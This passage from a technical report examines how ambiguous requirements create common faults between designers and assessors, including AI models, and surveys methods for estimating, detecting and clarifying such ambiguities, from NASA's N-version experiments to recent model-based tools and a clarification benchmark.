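The covariance would disappear if the assessor worked from a separately written statement with an independent 5% chance of being misleading. Silent failures would then fall to 0.16%. Salako and Strigini prove that when two processes are alike in every respect, replacing a common influence with two independent ones never makes the average pair less reliable. But each replacement must be as good as the original, and a hastily written second statement might not be.

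### The dependency factor

Bishop measures how far two programs depart from independence with a dependency factor,

D = P_ab/(P_a P_b),

where P_a and P_b are the chances that each program fails and P_ab is the chance that both fail on the same input. D is 1 if failures are independent, more than 1 if they coincide more often than chance predicts, and less than 1 if they coincide less often. In the example, D is 0.0181/(0.0395 × 0.0395), or about 11.6. Multiplying D by the assessor's own error rate gives the share of the designer's misreadings that the assessor misses: 11.6 × 3.95% = 46%.

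In a follow-up to PODS, the reactor-protection project, researchers modified the programs so that they could switch individual faults on, and measured D for every pair of faults. Bishop does not give the exact range of D, but the graph's scale runs from 0.001 to 10,000, and the extreme values were far outside what independence could explain.

Most of the high values involved known faults that came from the requirements specification. Others occurred without any shared mistake because, as in the launch interceptor programs, an error stayed hidden whenever another condition made the output true. In that case D is about 1/P₀, where P₀ is the chance that a correct program's output is false. If a correct program's output is false on one input in a hundred, D is about 100 even for unrelated errors. The lowest values occurred because one program's fault always produced a wrong 1 and the other's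 always produced a wrong 0, so the two programs could never both be wrong on the same input.

D describes the result of one experiment and is a poor basis for predicting another. *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2014) examines pairs of programs from Knight and Leveson's experiment, one from each university. On average, these pairs failed 30 times as often as they would have if the programs failed independently, but 64 times less often than a single program. These two ratios cannot both hold for programs of different reliability, though people quote such ratios as if they would hold elsewhere. If better methods made each program a hundred times more reliable, pairs would fail about once in a billion inputs by the first ratio and about once in ten million by the second. Popov and colleagues know of no theory that favours either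 ratio.

Both measures change in the invented example. Making the text clearer raises D from 11.6 to 14.6, even though silent failures fall by four-fifths. A client who tried to minimize D would conclude that the clearer text had made things worse. It is more useful to estimate how many requirements are misleading and how often the assessor misreads them.

### Estimating the inputs with planted misreadings

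A client can test an assessor with designs that deliberately follow a wrong reading of a requirement. The customer must first have confirmed the intended reading. The client mixes these designs with correct ones, submits them all with the original wording of the requirements, and counts how many of the wrong designs the assessor passes. The correct designs are needed to catch an assessor that rejects everything, which would otherwise get a perfect score.

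If the planted misreadings are typical of the ones designers make, the share the assessor passes estimates the 46% in the example. That share also includes faults the assessor misses because it never tries the right input. The estimate will be rough unless the trial is large. If an assessor passes 14 of 30 wrong designs, the 95% confidence interval runs from 28% to 66%. If it passes 46 of 100, the interval runs from 36% to 56%.

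The choice of which misreadings to plant matters just as much. An assessor will easily catch a misreading so strange that no designer would make it. Even realistic misreadings can give a wrong estimate of how many the assessor misses if they are planted in the wrong proportions. Take the case where readers misread half of the misleading requirements 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Planting one misreading in each misleading requirement would suggest that the assessor misses 60% of them. But designers misread the first kind three times as often, so the assessor would actually miss 75% of the misreadings that designers make in misleading requirements. It is therefore better to collect misreadings from real designers. This is fairly easy with an AI designer, because the client can run it many times on requirements with confirmed readings and keep the designs that come out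 wrong.

The customer could estimate the designer's error rate by checking a random sample of requirements in the finished design. If a sample of 60 contains no errors, the customer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 5%.

A trial that plants misreadings can include only those that somebody has already noticed, so it would have missed the one in the water-tank rule before somebody pointed it out. Unnoticed misreadings are the hardest for an assessor to catch, so the trial will probably make the assessor look better than it is.

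*Simulating Specification Errors and Ambiguities in Systems Employing Design Diversity* (1997) describes an automatic way to plant errors. To simulate a specification error, Voas and Kassab find where each version carries out a given instruction and shift the result by the same amount in all of them. To simulate an ambiguity, they shift it in only some versions. They then check whether the voter's decision changes.

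A trial of the method for specification errors used five student programs that control traffic lights. Combining 11 instructions with 510 inputs gave 5,610 cases. The programs had a majority answer in 69% of the cases before the error was planted, and the error changed the decision in 23% of those. The red light for eastbound traffic was the most sensitive, apparently because the programmers had found simultaneous requests from several lanes confusing and because the tests used that light often.

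This experiment tested a voter, so it doesn't measure how often an assessor would catch a misreading. A client can use the method mainly to find which requirements would do the most damage if misread, and so decide where to plant misreadings and what to ask the customer about first. However, a fixed shift in a number may look nothing like a plausible misreading, and Voas and Kassab say that they cannot easily simulate an omission.

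### Two lines of evidence that rest on one specification

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) examines how much confidence a safety case gains from a second line of evidence. In its model, a program has passed a long series of tests without a failure, and someone has also proved that it meets its specification. The safety claim is that the program fails on no more than one demand in a thousand. The paper uses "doubt" to mean the probability that this claim is false despite both pieces of evidence.

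The tests depend on an oracle and the proof depends on the specification, either of which may be wrong. Littlewood and Wright pessimistically assume that every program passes a proof against a wrong specification and that a wrong oracle never reports a failure. They also allow for a link between errors in the specification and errors in the oracle, since an error in the first is likely to be repeated in the second.

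That link can change the doubt by a factor of more than 400. In one example, the specification has an 80% chance of being correct, and the program has passed 4,602 tests. The doubt is 0.00022 if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, and 0.098 if it is always wrong when the specification is wrong. The test results and the proof are the same in both cases. An AI assessor that works out its expected results from the specification is closer to the second case.

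Littlewood and Wright report that a second line of evidence can cut the doubt to about a third, based on an example where the doubt is 0.12 with either line alone and 0.045 with both. But in that example the oracle is right 71% of the time when the specification is wrong and only 38% of the time when it is right. A shared specification would tend to make the oracle right more often when the specification is right. They give the covariance between the correctness of the specification and that of the oracle as +0.075, but the probabilities they list make it −0.075. With the positive value, their own formula gives a doubt of about 0.09, so the second line helps much less than they report. In another of their examples, where the link is positive, adding the proof to testing reduces the doubt only from 0.074 to 0.062.

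Additional favourable evidence can even lower confidence. In one of their cases, testing alone gives 99.96% confidence in the claim, and adding a successful proof lowers it to 96.7%. This happens because a wrong specification lets every program through, so a pass is also some evidence that the specification is wrong. Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts would hold the beliefs needed for such a large drop. Still, when an assessor has never objected to anything, the client faces the same question of whether the designs were good or the assessor cannot see what is wrong with them. Planting misreadings is a direct way to find out.

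### What the models cannot supply

Littlewood and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone could estimate difficulty for a new project, because this would take many separately written programs. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, likewise call Eckhardt and Lee's model essentially conceptual. A client can now have an AI model write a hundred programs from the same requirement, which removes part of the obstacle. But to count the failures, the client still has to know the intended reading of the requirement, which is what they were unsure about.

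The results are also averages. In the example, 1.9% of approved requirements are wrong, but that figure doesn't show which ones. Littlewood and colleagues recommend the models for deciding how to build a system and warn that they don't replace evaluating the finished system. Salako and Strigini's rules show which of two options is better on average, but not by how much.

The example assumes that, for a given wording, the designer and the assessor err independently, but two AI models may have other habits in common. In the worst case, the assessor would repeat every misreading the designer made of a misleading requirement, and would miss 76% of the designer's misreadings instead of 46%. The calculation also counts every misreading equally, whereas a client would need to weight each one by how often the relevant inputs occur and how much harm a wrong output could do.

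Finally, the models work with the proportion of requirements that are misleading. They cannot identify which 50 of the 1,000 those are.

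## Finding requirements that can be read in more than one way

A client can look for ambiguous requirements by having several people or AI models interpret each one separately and comparing their interpretations. Where these differ, the client can ask the requirement's author what it means. Each reader should say how the requirement applies to a particular case, because two readers can both call a requirement clear and still understand it differently.

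### Asking people what a requirement means

Engineers have traditionally used inspections to look for ambiguity, with several people reading a document and discussing its faults. Ribeiro (2016) notes that repeated inspections and discussions seem to resolve ambiguity in practice, but warns that they may miss the kinds that readers resolve subconsciously. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) point out that customers and developers can disagree about a requirement without knowing it, and discussion won't help if nobody knows to raise the issue. Berry and colleagues cite requirements specialist Don Gause's list of the five most important sources of requirements failure, which includes unrecognized disambiguation.

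A poll can get around this by asking each person what should happen in a specific case. Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues (2021), in *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?*, polled 104 people who work with requirements, nearly all in Germany. For 12 conditional requirements, such as "If A, then B", they asked what should happen when A does not occur. Of the answers, 46.9% were that B must not happen either, and 51% were that the requirement does not specify what happens. The other 2.1% were for an option that the researchers had included to catch careless reading.

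Such a difference can change what an assessor tests. Suppose the requirement is that the system shows a message if it detects an error. A tester who gives the first answer will check that no message appears when there is no error. A tester who gives the second may never try that case, and would then pass a program that always shows the message.

People disagreed even when the subject was familiar. Four of the requirements described an automatic car door, which everyone could picture, and 54% of the answers ruled out B without A. For four others, which came from aerospace systems, 53% said the requirement left this open. The choice of words did affect how people read the timing. In one requirement with "while", 84 of the 104 people thought the two events were simultaneous. In one with "when", 34 chose simultaneous, 43 chose immediately afterwards and 19 chose some later time.

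For most of the 12 requirements, respondents split almost evenly on the first question, so polling a few readers would have been enough to reveal the disagreement. But the pollsters had to know to ask about the case without A. A poll on the water-tank rule would have shown no disagreement unless one of its questions mentioned waves.

Software can suggest which requirements to ask about. *TAPHSIR* (2022) describes a tool that looks for ambiguous pronouns. In its evaluation, the tool found every ambiguous requirement, including those that people had read differently while each thought the meaning was clear. That is a good result, but it covers only pronouns that readers found confusing or interpreted differently.

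### Comparing programs written by a model

A client can check whether a requirement has more than one reading by having a model write many programs from it, each of which implements one interpretation. The client then runs all the programs on the same inputs and groups those that give the same outputs. The number of groups suggests how many readings the model has produced. When two groups differ on an input, the client can ask the requirement's author what the output should be. Some groups will come from ordinary bugs, so a difference does not prove that the requirement is ambiguous.

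Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, built a tool called SpecFix on this idea. It samples 20 programs per requirement, has the model generate test inputs, and groups the programs by their outputs. It then measures how divided they are by their semantic entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of programs in group i. H is 0 if all the programs behave alike, and it rises as they spread over more groups.

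One task was to swap the case of all letters in a message and replace the vowels. DeepSeek-V3 did both in only 10% of its programs. The other 90% wrongly swapped the case of the consonants alone, so a majority vote would have chosen the misreading. SpecFix instead checks each group of programs against the worked examples in the requirement, then rewrites the text to favour a group that satisfies them. Here it added the word "Additionally" to show that there were two operations, and the model then got the task right every time.

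Another task was to delete "repeating" connections from a network. All 20 programs kept one copy of each repeated connection, but the author wanted every copy removed. The entropy was 0, so comparing the programs would not have revealed the misreading. SpecFix found the problem only because the requirement included an example, which all 20 programs failed.

On two sets of short programming tasks, SpecFix changed 24% of the requirements, and the models' success rate on those rose from about 46% to 61%. Most of the improvement came from the examples. In a test with GPT-4o, reducing disagreement alone improved the success rate by 0.9%, satisfying the examples alone by 4.2%, and doing both by 6.8%. The models are old, but the reason for the difference is not specific to them. Making programs agree helps little unless something else shows which reading is right.

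### The audit of 64 dialysis requirements

Hall and Eiers compared translations into logic instead of programs. This allows a more thorough comparison, because a solver (a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, or shows that there are none) can cover every possible input rather than a sample. They applied the method to 64 requirements for Mashkoor's dialysis machine:

1. They fixed a list of 85 variables, such as flow rates and whether the alarm is on, so that all the translations would use the same names.
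2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated each requirement five times. Each translation was a fresh request, with a setting that makes the output vary.
3. The solver compared the translations in pairs, searching for a state of the machine that one allows and the other forbids. If there is no such state in either direction, the two translations are equivalent.
4. Where the solver found such a state, the model used it to rewrite the requirement.
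5. The model then translated the new text five times, and the process repeated until all the translations agreed.

For example, one requirement is that the temperature of the dialysis fluid must be "within 33 to 40°C". One translation allowed both end values, another excluded both, and a third allowed 40°C but not 33°C. The solver identified 33°C and 40°C as the Celsius values where the translations differed, and the rewritten requirement adds the word "inclusive". The method also found the overlap at 200 mL/min in the limits on air.

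The audit flagged 12 of the 64 requirements. After the rewrite, it flagged none, and Hall and Eiers report that agreement between pairs of translations rose from 44% to 100%.

The 44% does not fit the rest of their results. All five translations agreed for 52 of the requirements, so at least 81% of the pairs must have agreed before any rewriting. They also report 14 different translations of one requirement, although the model made only five. They may have counted separate conditions within one translation as different readings. That would explain why the audit flagged a requirement to enter bypass mode and sound an alarm, and why the rewrite hardly changed its wording. If so, some of the 12 requirements were not ambiguous, and agreement improved much less than reported.

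### Whether the final readings were the intended ones

Hall and Eiers do not report that a person checked whether the 12 rewritten requirements still meant what their original writers intended. Their tool shows each rewrite to the user, but in the experiment they counted a rewrite as successful once the translations agreed. They acknowledge that they did not directly measure faithfulness to the original intent.

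At least two of the rewrites appear to change the requirement. One requirement originally had a pump deliver an anticoagulant, which stops blood from clotting, "at the set rate or set volume". The rewrite says "at exactly the set rate" and omits volume. Another requirement said that the blood pump "cannot be started" once someone has confirmed that the filter is empty. The rewrite says it cannot be "started or kept running", so a pump already running would have to stop. Either change might be what the authors wanted, but only they could say so. A model can reach 100% agreement by making any definite choice, even one the authors did not intend.

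Hall and Eiers also had the model translate its formulas back into English and then into logic again. All 64 of the resulting formulas were equivalent to the originals. This shows that the model translates consistently, but a misreading would pass this test as easily as a correct reading.

A different check may have exposed two misreadings that the five translations shared. One requirement limits the "conductivity parameter" of the dialysis fluid to between 12.5 and 16.0 mS/cm, and another specifies what to do when the conductivity goes outside its limits. In the model's logic, the first guarantees that the conductivity never leaves the range, so the second never applies. The first seems more likely to restrict what an operator can set. Similarly, the model translated a rule about the distance between the blood pressure and its lower alarm limit as a guarantee that the pressure always stays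 above the limit, so the low-pressure alarm would never trigger.

Neither of those rules was among the 12, so comparing translations had not cast doubt on them. The solver flagged them in a check for requirements that the rest of the specification made redundant. Hall and Eiers leave it to an engineer to decide what is wrong in such cases. This check is worth running on any formalized specification, because it can expose a misreading even if every reader shares it.

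### How many readers it takes

Suppose that a requirement has two readings and that each reader independently chooses the more popular one with probability q. The chance that n readers all agree, and so reveal nothing, is

qⁿ + (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Readers who choose the popular reading | Chance that 5 all agree | Chance that 20 all agree | Readers needed for a 95% chance of a split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | almost 0% | 6 |
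| 70% | 17% | 0.1% | 9 |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 29 |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 59 |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 299 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | no number is enough |

Five readers are enough to detect the ambiguity in a requirement that splits readers evenly, like most of those in Fischbach and colleagues' poll, but they will usually miss it if 90% of readers take the requirement the same way. The audit can therefore rule out very little for the 52 dialysis requirements on which all five translations agreed. With five unanimous readings, a client can be 95% confident only that any other reading would turn up less than 45% of the time. Twenty unanimous readings lower that limit to 14%.

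A small panel of readers misses some of the most dangerous requirements, which are the ones most people misread. If half of all readers misread a requirement, an independent designer and assessor will both misread it 25% of the time. Clarifying every requirement on which five other readers disagree with one another would reduce this to 1.6%. If 90% of readers misread it, the designer and assessor will both do so 81% of the time, and the same precaution would reduce this only to 48%.

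Correlated readers are even less likely to reveal an ambiguity. As an invented example, suppose the less popular reading appears 10% of the time on average, but a given model never produces it for half of the requirements and produces it 20% of the time for the other half. Twenty samples from that model will all agree 51% of the time, compared with 12% for independent readers, and taking more samples can't bring this below 50%. If the client instead takes four samples from each of five models with unrelated blind spots, all 20 will agree only 17% of the time. Real models' blind spots are probably related.

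### Searching for cases that the text leaves out

Comparing readers' interpretations cannot reveal an omission that they all fill in the same way, like the missing instruction to sort a list in Haing and colleagues' experiment. To find such omissions, someone has to go through the possible cases and check what the text requires in each.

Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, looked for ambiguities in the specifications of six protocols that components of 5G mobile networks use to exchange messages. For each combination of component state and incoming message, they counted the next states that the specification allows. If there is exactly one, the case is unambiguous. If there are none, the specification has an omission, which they call a gap. If there are two or more, the text is too loose, which they call a fork.

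There are far too many combinations to list, so their tool, SpecLens, gives a model narrower questions: whether a rule applies in a given state, what effects the rule has, in what order events may happen, and whether something must eventually happen. For each doubtful case, the model lists two to four behaviours that the text permits. An ordinary program then checks whether anyone could observe the difference between them, and discards the case if not.

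Of 197 findings made with GPT-5.4 mini, Dang and colleagues confirmed 40 by reading the code of two independent 5G programs, and two experts agreed on another 145. Across all the models they used, the two programs behaved differently in tests of 60 findings. In one case, both programs received a valid command to release a session that no longer existed. One released a single session, while the other cut the device's entire connection.

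Stronger models did not make SpecLens unnecessary. Dang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 whole specifications and had them search for problems without a prescribed method. The two models reported 530 problems, of which 244 (46%) were genuine. Another 185 were choices that the standards leave open on purpose. In a smaller comparison, this unguided search missed about a third of the problems SpecLens had found.

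Nobody knows how many omissions SpecLens missed, because no complete list exists to compare its findings with. Dang and colleagues tested it only on network protocols, but similar questions should also work for a dialysis machine, which has states and incoming signals too.

### Asking a model whether a requirement is good

Models have done badly when asked directly whether a requirement is ambiguous, though this would be a much simpler method. Yang, Hu and colleagues asked their older models about both the clear and the ambiguous versions of the tasks in Orchid. Only about half of the requirements that the models called ambiguous were, which is no better than guessing if there are equal numbers of each. On one group of tasks, Claude 3.5 flagged 97% of the ambiguous versions, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 94% of the clear ones. Even when the models were right, they often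 could not point to the words responsible for the ambiguity.

Rewriting requirements based on such verdicts can make results worse. When Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o judge and rewrite requirements directly, it changed 63% of them on one benchmark and 83% on the other, and its success rate fell by about two percentage points on each.

In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), Shefa, Salado and colleagues tested ten models, nine of them released in August 2025 or later, on a wider range of faults. Three evaluators first agreed on the faults in 13 requirements for a robotic device on the International Space Station. Each model then judged the requirements 100 times, using a description of the project. In a typical run, Claude Opus 4.7 found 33% of the faults and wrongly reported faults on 11% of the points that had none. It missed half of the ambiguities and called a third of the unambiguous requirements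 ambiguous.

Opus 4.7 did worst on faults that depend on what the project is for. It typically missed 89% of the faults of correctness, where a requirement doesn't accurately represent the need behind it, and it missed every fault of necessity in all 100 runs. These percentages rest on very few cases. The published rates fit a total of 30 faults, of which nine concerned correctness, four ambiguity and only one necessity.

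GPT-5 found the most faults, a median of 47%, but its false alarm rate was 24%. (The abstract attributes the 47% to an Anthropic model, but the results attribute it to GPT-5.) The newer GPT-5.5 found only 30%. A client therefore can't assume that the latest model is the best judge, although the study includes no models released after April 2026.

Comparing readings would not make up for the weakness on correctness. If a requirement clearly states the wrong limit, every careful reader will understand it the same way, so finding the error takes someone who knows what the limit should be.

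### Choosing which readers to add

Drawing more samples from one model is the cheapest addition, and it helps as long as the model sometimes produces the less common reading. Five samples are too few, and 20 or 30 would be a more sensible minimum for a requirement that matters. Beyond that, the client is mostly paying for samples that miss the same readings.

Adding other models should help more, but the evidence is modest. In Orchid, ambiguity increased the conflicts between different models' programs by only about five percentage points. Jia and colleagues found that a requirement rewritten by one model usually improved other models' results, by 9.6% on average, which suggests that different models have trouble with some of the same wording. Another option is to change the form of the answer. In one case in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), translations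 into a second formal language favoured a different reading.

Having one system imitate readers with different backgrounds is less promising. Nair and Anish (2026) tried this in *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities*. They simulated a novice, an intermediate reader and an expert by giving each a larger collection of Wikipedia articles than the last. A model generated questions about doubtful terms, and the system searched each collection for passages that might answer them. It flagged a requirement if it could not find three sufficiently similar passages, one from each collection.

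Nair and Anish used 60% of a set of 288 requirements for road and weather systems to decide how similar the passages had to be. On the other 40%, the best model's recall was about 0.75, averaged over ambiguous and unambiguous requirements. The system missed an ambiguity in "data submission errors" because the answers from all three collections were vague but similar. The larger collections also include the articles in the smaller ones, so the same passage can appear in all three and be counted as agreement. Some of the system's proposed rewrites changed the original meaning, and Nair and Anish insist that an analyst approve each one.

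Human domain experts cost more, though perhaps less than a client would expect, since the two who labelled those 288 requirements spent about six hours each. Their main advantage is knowing which cases occur in practice, such as waves in a tank or an operator who sets a volume instead of a rate. They can still disagree with each other, as the poll on conditionals suggests, so the customer still needs to confirm what a requirement means after an expert has interpreted it.

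Requirements that models read differently will go to the client anyway, so experts' time is best spent on those that every model reads the same way, starting with the ones where a mistake would do the most harm. For these, the client can ask an expert to describe a few unusual situations and say what the system should do in each, before showing the expert what the models expected it to do.

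## Asking for clarification and passing on the answer

Finding an unclear requirement only helps if someone with authority settles what it means and the answer reaches everyone who works from the text. A mistaken answer that goes to both the designer and the assessor creates a shared misreading, which both will defend as an official ruling.

### What the NASA teams asked

*Development of N-Version Software Samples for an Experiment in Software Fault Tolerance* (Lauterbach, 1987) provides an unusually full record of this process in NASA's navigation experiment, reprinting the twenty teams' questions and the replies. A team emailed its question to an assistant at its own university, who forwarded it to coordinators at the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina. The coordinators sent every question and answer to all the teams and issued ten announcements on the most disputed points.

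Sources give different totals for the number of questions. Lauterbach's summary gives "over 202", but the detailed count is 242. The larger number must be right, because Lauterbach reports that 87 questions, or 36% of the total, revealed ambiguities, and 87 is 36% of 242 but not of 202. Another 30 questions (12%) revealed errors. Bishop cites an average of 150 questions per team, which would make 3,000 altogether. The record shows about 12 per team, so Bishop's figure is probably a mistake.

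Some of the 242 questions repeated others in different words, since a team might ask before another team's answer had arrived. About 28% showed that the team lacked the necessary mathematics or had not studied the text. But almost half revealed a real problem in the specification, which several researchers had reviewed for a couple of months.

One of the simplest problems was in a table for a cockpit display, which forms each character by lighting some of seven bars labelled A to G. A North Carolina team pointed out that the letter D had the same bars as the digit 3 and that the letter E was missing. It also asked whether the entry for N was right. The coordinators corrected D, replied that the display never shows an E, and confirmed N. They later reversed the last two answers, because the display shows some readings in hexadecimal, which uses E as a digit, and N needed another bar. Meanwhile,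 an Illinois team had asked them to confirm that D should use bars BCDEG instead of ABCDG. The coordinators replied "Confirmed" but then gave the wrong set, ABCDG.

A harder dispute was about LINOUT, an output that reports the acceleration each sensor measures. The sensors sit in pairs and are slightly out of line, and a program can correct a sensor's reading for this misalignment only if the sensor's partner works. One page of the specification called for corrected values in LINOUT. Another called for uncorrected readings in a later calculation if one sensor of a pair had failed. The dispute was over what LINOUT should contain for a working sensor if the program discovers, after making the corrections, that the sensor's partner is faulty.

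The coordinators gave contradictory answers. In one, they told an Illinois team not to go back to the uncorrected value, and in another, they implied to a North Carolina team that it should. A North Carolina team then sent an example in which a faulty sensor reads 7.31 metres per second squared and its working partner reads the true value, 6.25. A program that keeps the corrected value reports 7.47 for the working sensor, and one that goes back to the uncorrected value reports 6.25. The coordinators admitted that their answer to Illinois had been wrong. They then changed the requirement so that LINOUT would always hold uncorrected readings, which made the question irrelevant.

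That example worked where a long exchange about wording had not, because the two readings produce different outputs for its input. It also helped that the team could compare both answers. If the coordinators had replied only to the team that asked, nobody outside their office would have seen the contradiction.

The same faulty pair also caused a problem in the program's final estimate of acceleration. Announcement IV told teams to use zero in place of the failed sensor's reading when correcting its partner's. Announcement V withdrew this as unacceptable in reality and supplied equations for using the uncorrected reading. A North Carolina team objected that the equations converted the measurements in the wrong order. The coordinators defended the equations. When the team explained its objection again step by step, the coordinators replied only that the method was acceptable. After a Virginia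 team raised the same objection, Announcement VIII revised the equations, and Announcement IX corrected Announcement VIII. The final method was essentially the one in the North Carolina team's second message.

By then a team needed to know which messages were still in force. An early answer had told everyone to compare a difference in metres per second squared with a limit in the sensors' raw units, known as counts. With the values in the test data, a sensor's reading could be wrong by 9 metres per second squared, nearly the acceleration of gravity, without exceeding that limit. Announcement II supplied the missing conversion, but a UCLA team still had to ask which of the two instructions applied. Lauterbach reports that messages reached universities at different times, so people were unsure of the order of the updates.

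The questions also exposed a mistake in the assessment. Teams in North Carolina and Virginia found that their vertical accelerations differed from the expected results, Virginia's by about twice the acceleration of gravity. The coordinators found an error in how the test data accounted for gravity, and they issued new test cases. A client should therefore let designers question expected results as well as requirements.

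Lauterbach estimates that the project could have avoided half the questions if one or two programmers had first built the system from the draft specification. That was expensive in 1985 because it took months of work. A client can now have an AI agent try to build the system first and list the choices it had to make, although the agent will leave out any choices it didn't notice.

### Checking that each correction arrives

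The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed a stricter procedure. Avizienis describes a coordinating team that collects all questions, consults experts if necessary, and replies either to the team that asked or to everyone. All messages are in writing, and the coordinators keep them. If two programs turn out to have related faults, the coordinators can search the messages for a "fault leak", a communication that passed the mistake on.

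Bishop reports that when the answer changes the specification, the coordinator sends the revision to all teams and later checks that each has acted on it. The NASA coordinators also sent their answers to everyone, but Lauterbach describes no such check. A check might have helped, since nine of the twenty NASA programs misapplied one late change.

In a UCLA project that used this procedure, six teams wrote flight-control software in six languages. Of the 93 faults found, only two were common faults related to the specification. One came from illegible text and the other from a team's failure to respond to a change. The researchers revised the procedure to prevent both. In the next project, run by the University of Iowa and the aerospace company Rockwell, no specification faults remained after acceptance testing.

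The procedure was only part of the reason for that result. *Improving the N-version programming process through the evolution of a design paradigm* (Lyu and He, 1993) explains that the 15 teams in the later project reused a revised specification of a real automatic landing problem. Earlier readers had therefore already found many of its defects. Bishop adds that the acceptance tests were far more extensive than in previous experiments.

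Bishop contrasts the 11 questions per team in that project with 150 in NASA's to show that a good initial specification keeps the coordinator from being overwhelmed. The advice is sensible, but the corrected figure for NASA's project is 12. The number of questions is also weak evidence of a specification's quality, because teams ask only about the problems they notice.

### When an answer plants a common fault

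Salako and Strigini describe a trade-off in sending answers to every team. Correcting an error in the specification removes a likely cause of common faults, but a revision prompted by one team's question may also spread that team's view of the problem to the others. Each program is then less likely to fail, but if one does fail, the others may be more likely to fail with it. The whole system's reliability depends on both probabilities.

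The developers of the Boeing 777 decided against diverse application software partly because they thought isolation would impede communication. Salako and Strigini reply that some communication may be better than either complete isolation or no diversity at all, but they offer no general rule for how much to allow.

The NASA record shows how one team's view can spread. An Illinois team asked the coordinators to confirm several assertions together, including one that certain misalignment angles were zero. The coordinators confirmed the assertions together as "one way of looking at the problem". A North Carolina team took this to mean that some angles in the input data would always be zero, and wrote back that it knew from experience they were not. The coordinators explained that they had confirmed only the combination of assertions. A less experienced team might have built the mistake into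 its program.

Another reply may have done more damage. A team asked whether programs should calculate offset values for sensors that had failed before the test began, and the coordinators answered no. Fifteen programs later turned out to omit certain calculations for sensors that had already failed. If these were the same calculations, the coordinators spread the fault, but the question record alone is not enough to tell whether they were.

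An invented example shows when sending an answer to both parties is worth the risk. Suppose a requirement has two readings, and without an answer the designer and the assessor may each misread it, independently of each other. An official answer is wrong 5% of the time, and whoever receives it follows it. The table gives the chance of a silent failure, where both parties are wrong, and the chance that they disagree.

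| Who receives the answer | Each misreads 60% of the time: silent failure | Disagreement | Each misreads 10% of the time: silent failure | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 36% | 48% | 1% | 18% |
| Designer only | 3% | 59% | 0.5% | 14% |
| Designer and assessor | 5% | 0% | 5% | 0% |

Giving the answer to both the designer and the assessor reduces silent failures only if the answer is wrong less often than both would have misread the requirement without it. Telling both is far better than telling neither when most readers misread the requirement, but it makes silent failures five times as common when few do. This is because an assessor who is given a wrong answer repeats the error instead of catching it.

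Telling only the designer gives the fewest silent failures in both cases, because the assessor can still expose a bad answer. But for a requirement that 60% of readers misread, nearly all the disputes would come from the assessor's misreading. The advantage would also shrink if the person answering tended to misread the requirement in the same way as the assessor.

How often the answer is wrong depends mainly on who gives it. A customer who knows what they want and understands the question will rarely be wrong, but an intermediary who interprets the same specification may do no better than the people who asked.

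### How much AI agents learn by asking

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current coding agents question a client before building software. It used 100 tasks based on real jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The coding agent received an incomplete request and could ask any number of questions. GPT-5.6 Luna played the client, using a complete list of requirements that the coding agent could not see. Another Luna agent reviewed each reply before the coding agent received it.

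When the coding agent decided it knew enough, the researchers saved the conversation and started two separate runs from it. In one, the agent built the software, which then had to pass acceptance tests. In the other, it answered questions about what the software should do (512 across all the tasks). Keeping the runs separate prevented the questions from revealing requirements to the agent building the software.

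The agents stopped asking too soon. On average, they obtained full details of only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the original request, depending on the model. These figures are low partly because the client's replies had to stay within the scope of each question, whereas a human client might mention something nobody had asked about.

The table gives three results for each model. The clarification score is the model's average mark on the questions, with half marks for an incomplete answer. The last column covers only requirements that the request left out and the client had fully explained.

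| Coding model | Clarification score | Tasks passed | Wrong or incomplete answers after a full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.5% | 67% | 5.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.0% | 63% | 8.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.3% | 60% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.1% | 57% | 13.2% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 81.3% | 55% | 9.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 76.8% | 54% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 76.9% | 49% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.8% | 49% | 17.9% |
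| GLM-5.3 Flash | 73.2% | 39% | 7.6% |

Models with higher clarification scores generally passed more tasks (correlation 0.89). GPT-6 Astra may have had an advantage because Li and colleagues used it to identify the requirements and help write the questions and tests.

To see how much the conversation helped, they also ran two of the models without it. Luna passed 6% of the tasks with no client to ask, 49% after asking, and 75% when it received the complete requirements at the start. GLM-5.3 Flash passed 5%, 39% and 71%. Asking helps a great deal, but the agents still fail many tasks because they don't ask enough.

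A correct understanding usually led to working software. When a model correctly answered a question about a requirement, its program passed the tests for that requirement 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 34% to 68% when the answer was wrong. For 6% to 8% of all requirements, the model gave the right answer but its program failed. In one task, Luna correctly stated that a program should report an error if its input was malformed, but return an empty result if the input was a valid empty list. Luna's code first converted every input to a list, so it treated an empty input of the wrong type as valid.

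The last column of the table matters most for an assessor because it shows that every model gave some wrong or incomplete answers even after a full explanation. Between 3% and 6% of the answers were plainly wrong, so a record of a question and its reply does not prove that the agent understood the reply. A client can check by asking the agent afterwards what the system should do in a particular case, as Li and colleagues did.

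Both models did much worse when they could keep asking questions while writing the program. Luna passed 26% of the tasks this way, compared with 49% when it asked everything first, and Flash fell from 39% to 13%. Both also answered fewer of the questions about requirements correctly. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents may have confused old assumptions with new answers, much as the NASA students did with their announcements. Whatever the cause, the client should settle as many questions as possible before work begins. In the original Upwork conversations, an average of 69% of the later requirements came up in the first quarter of the exchange.

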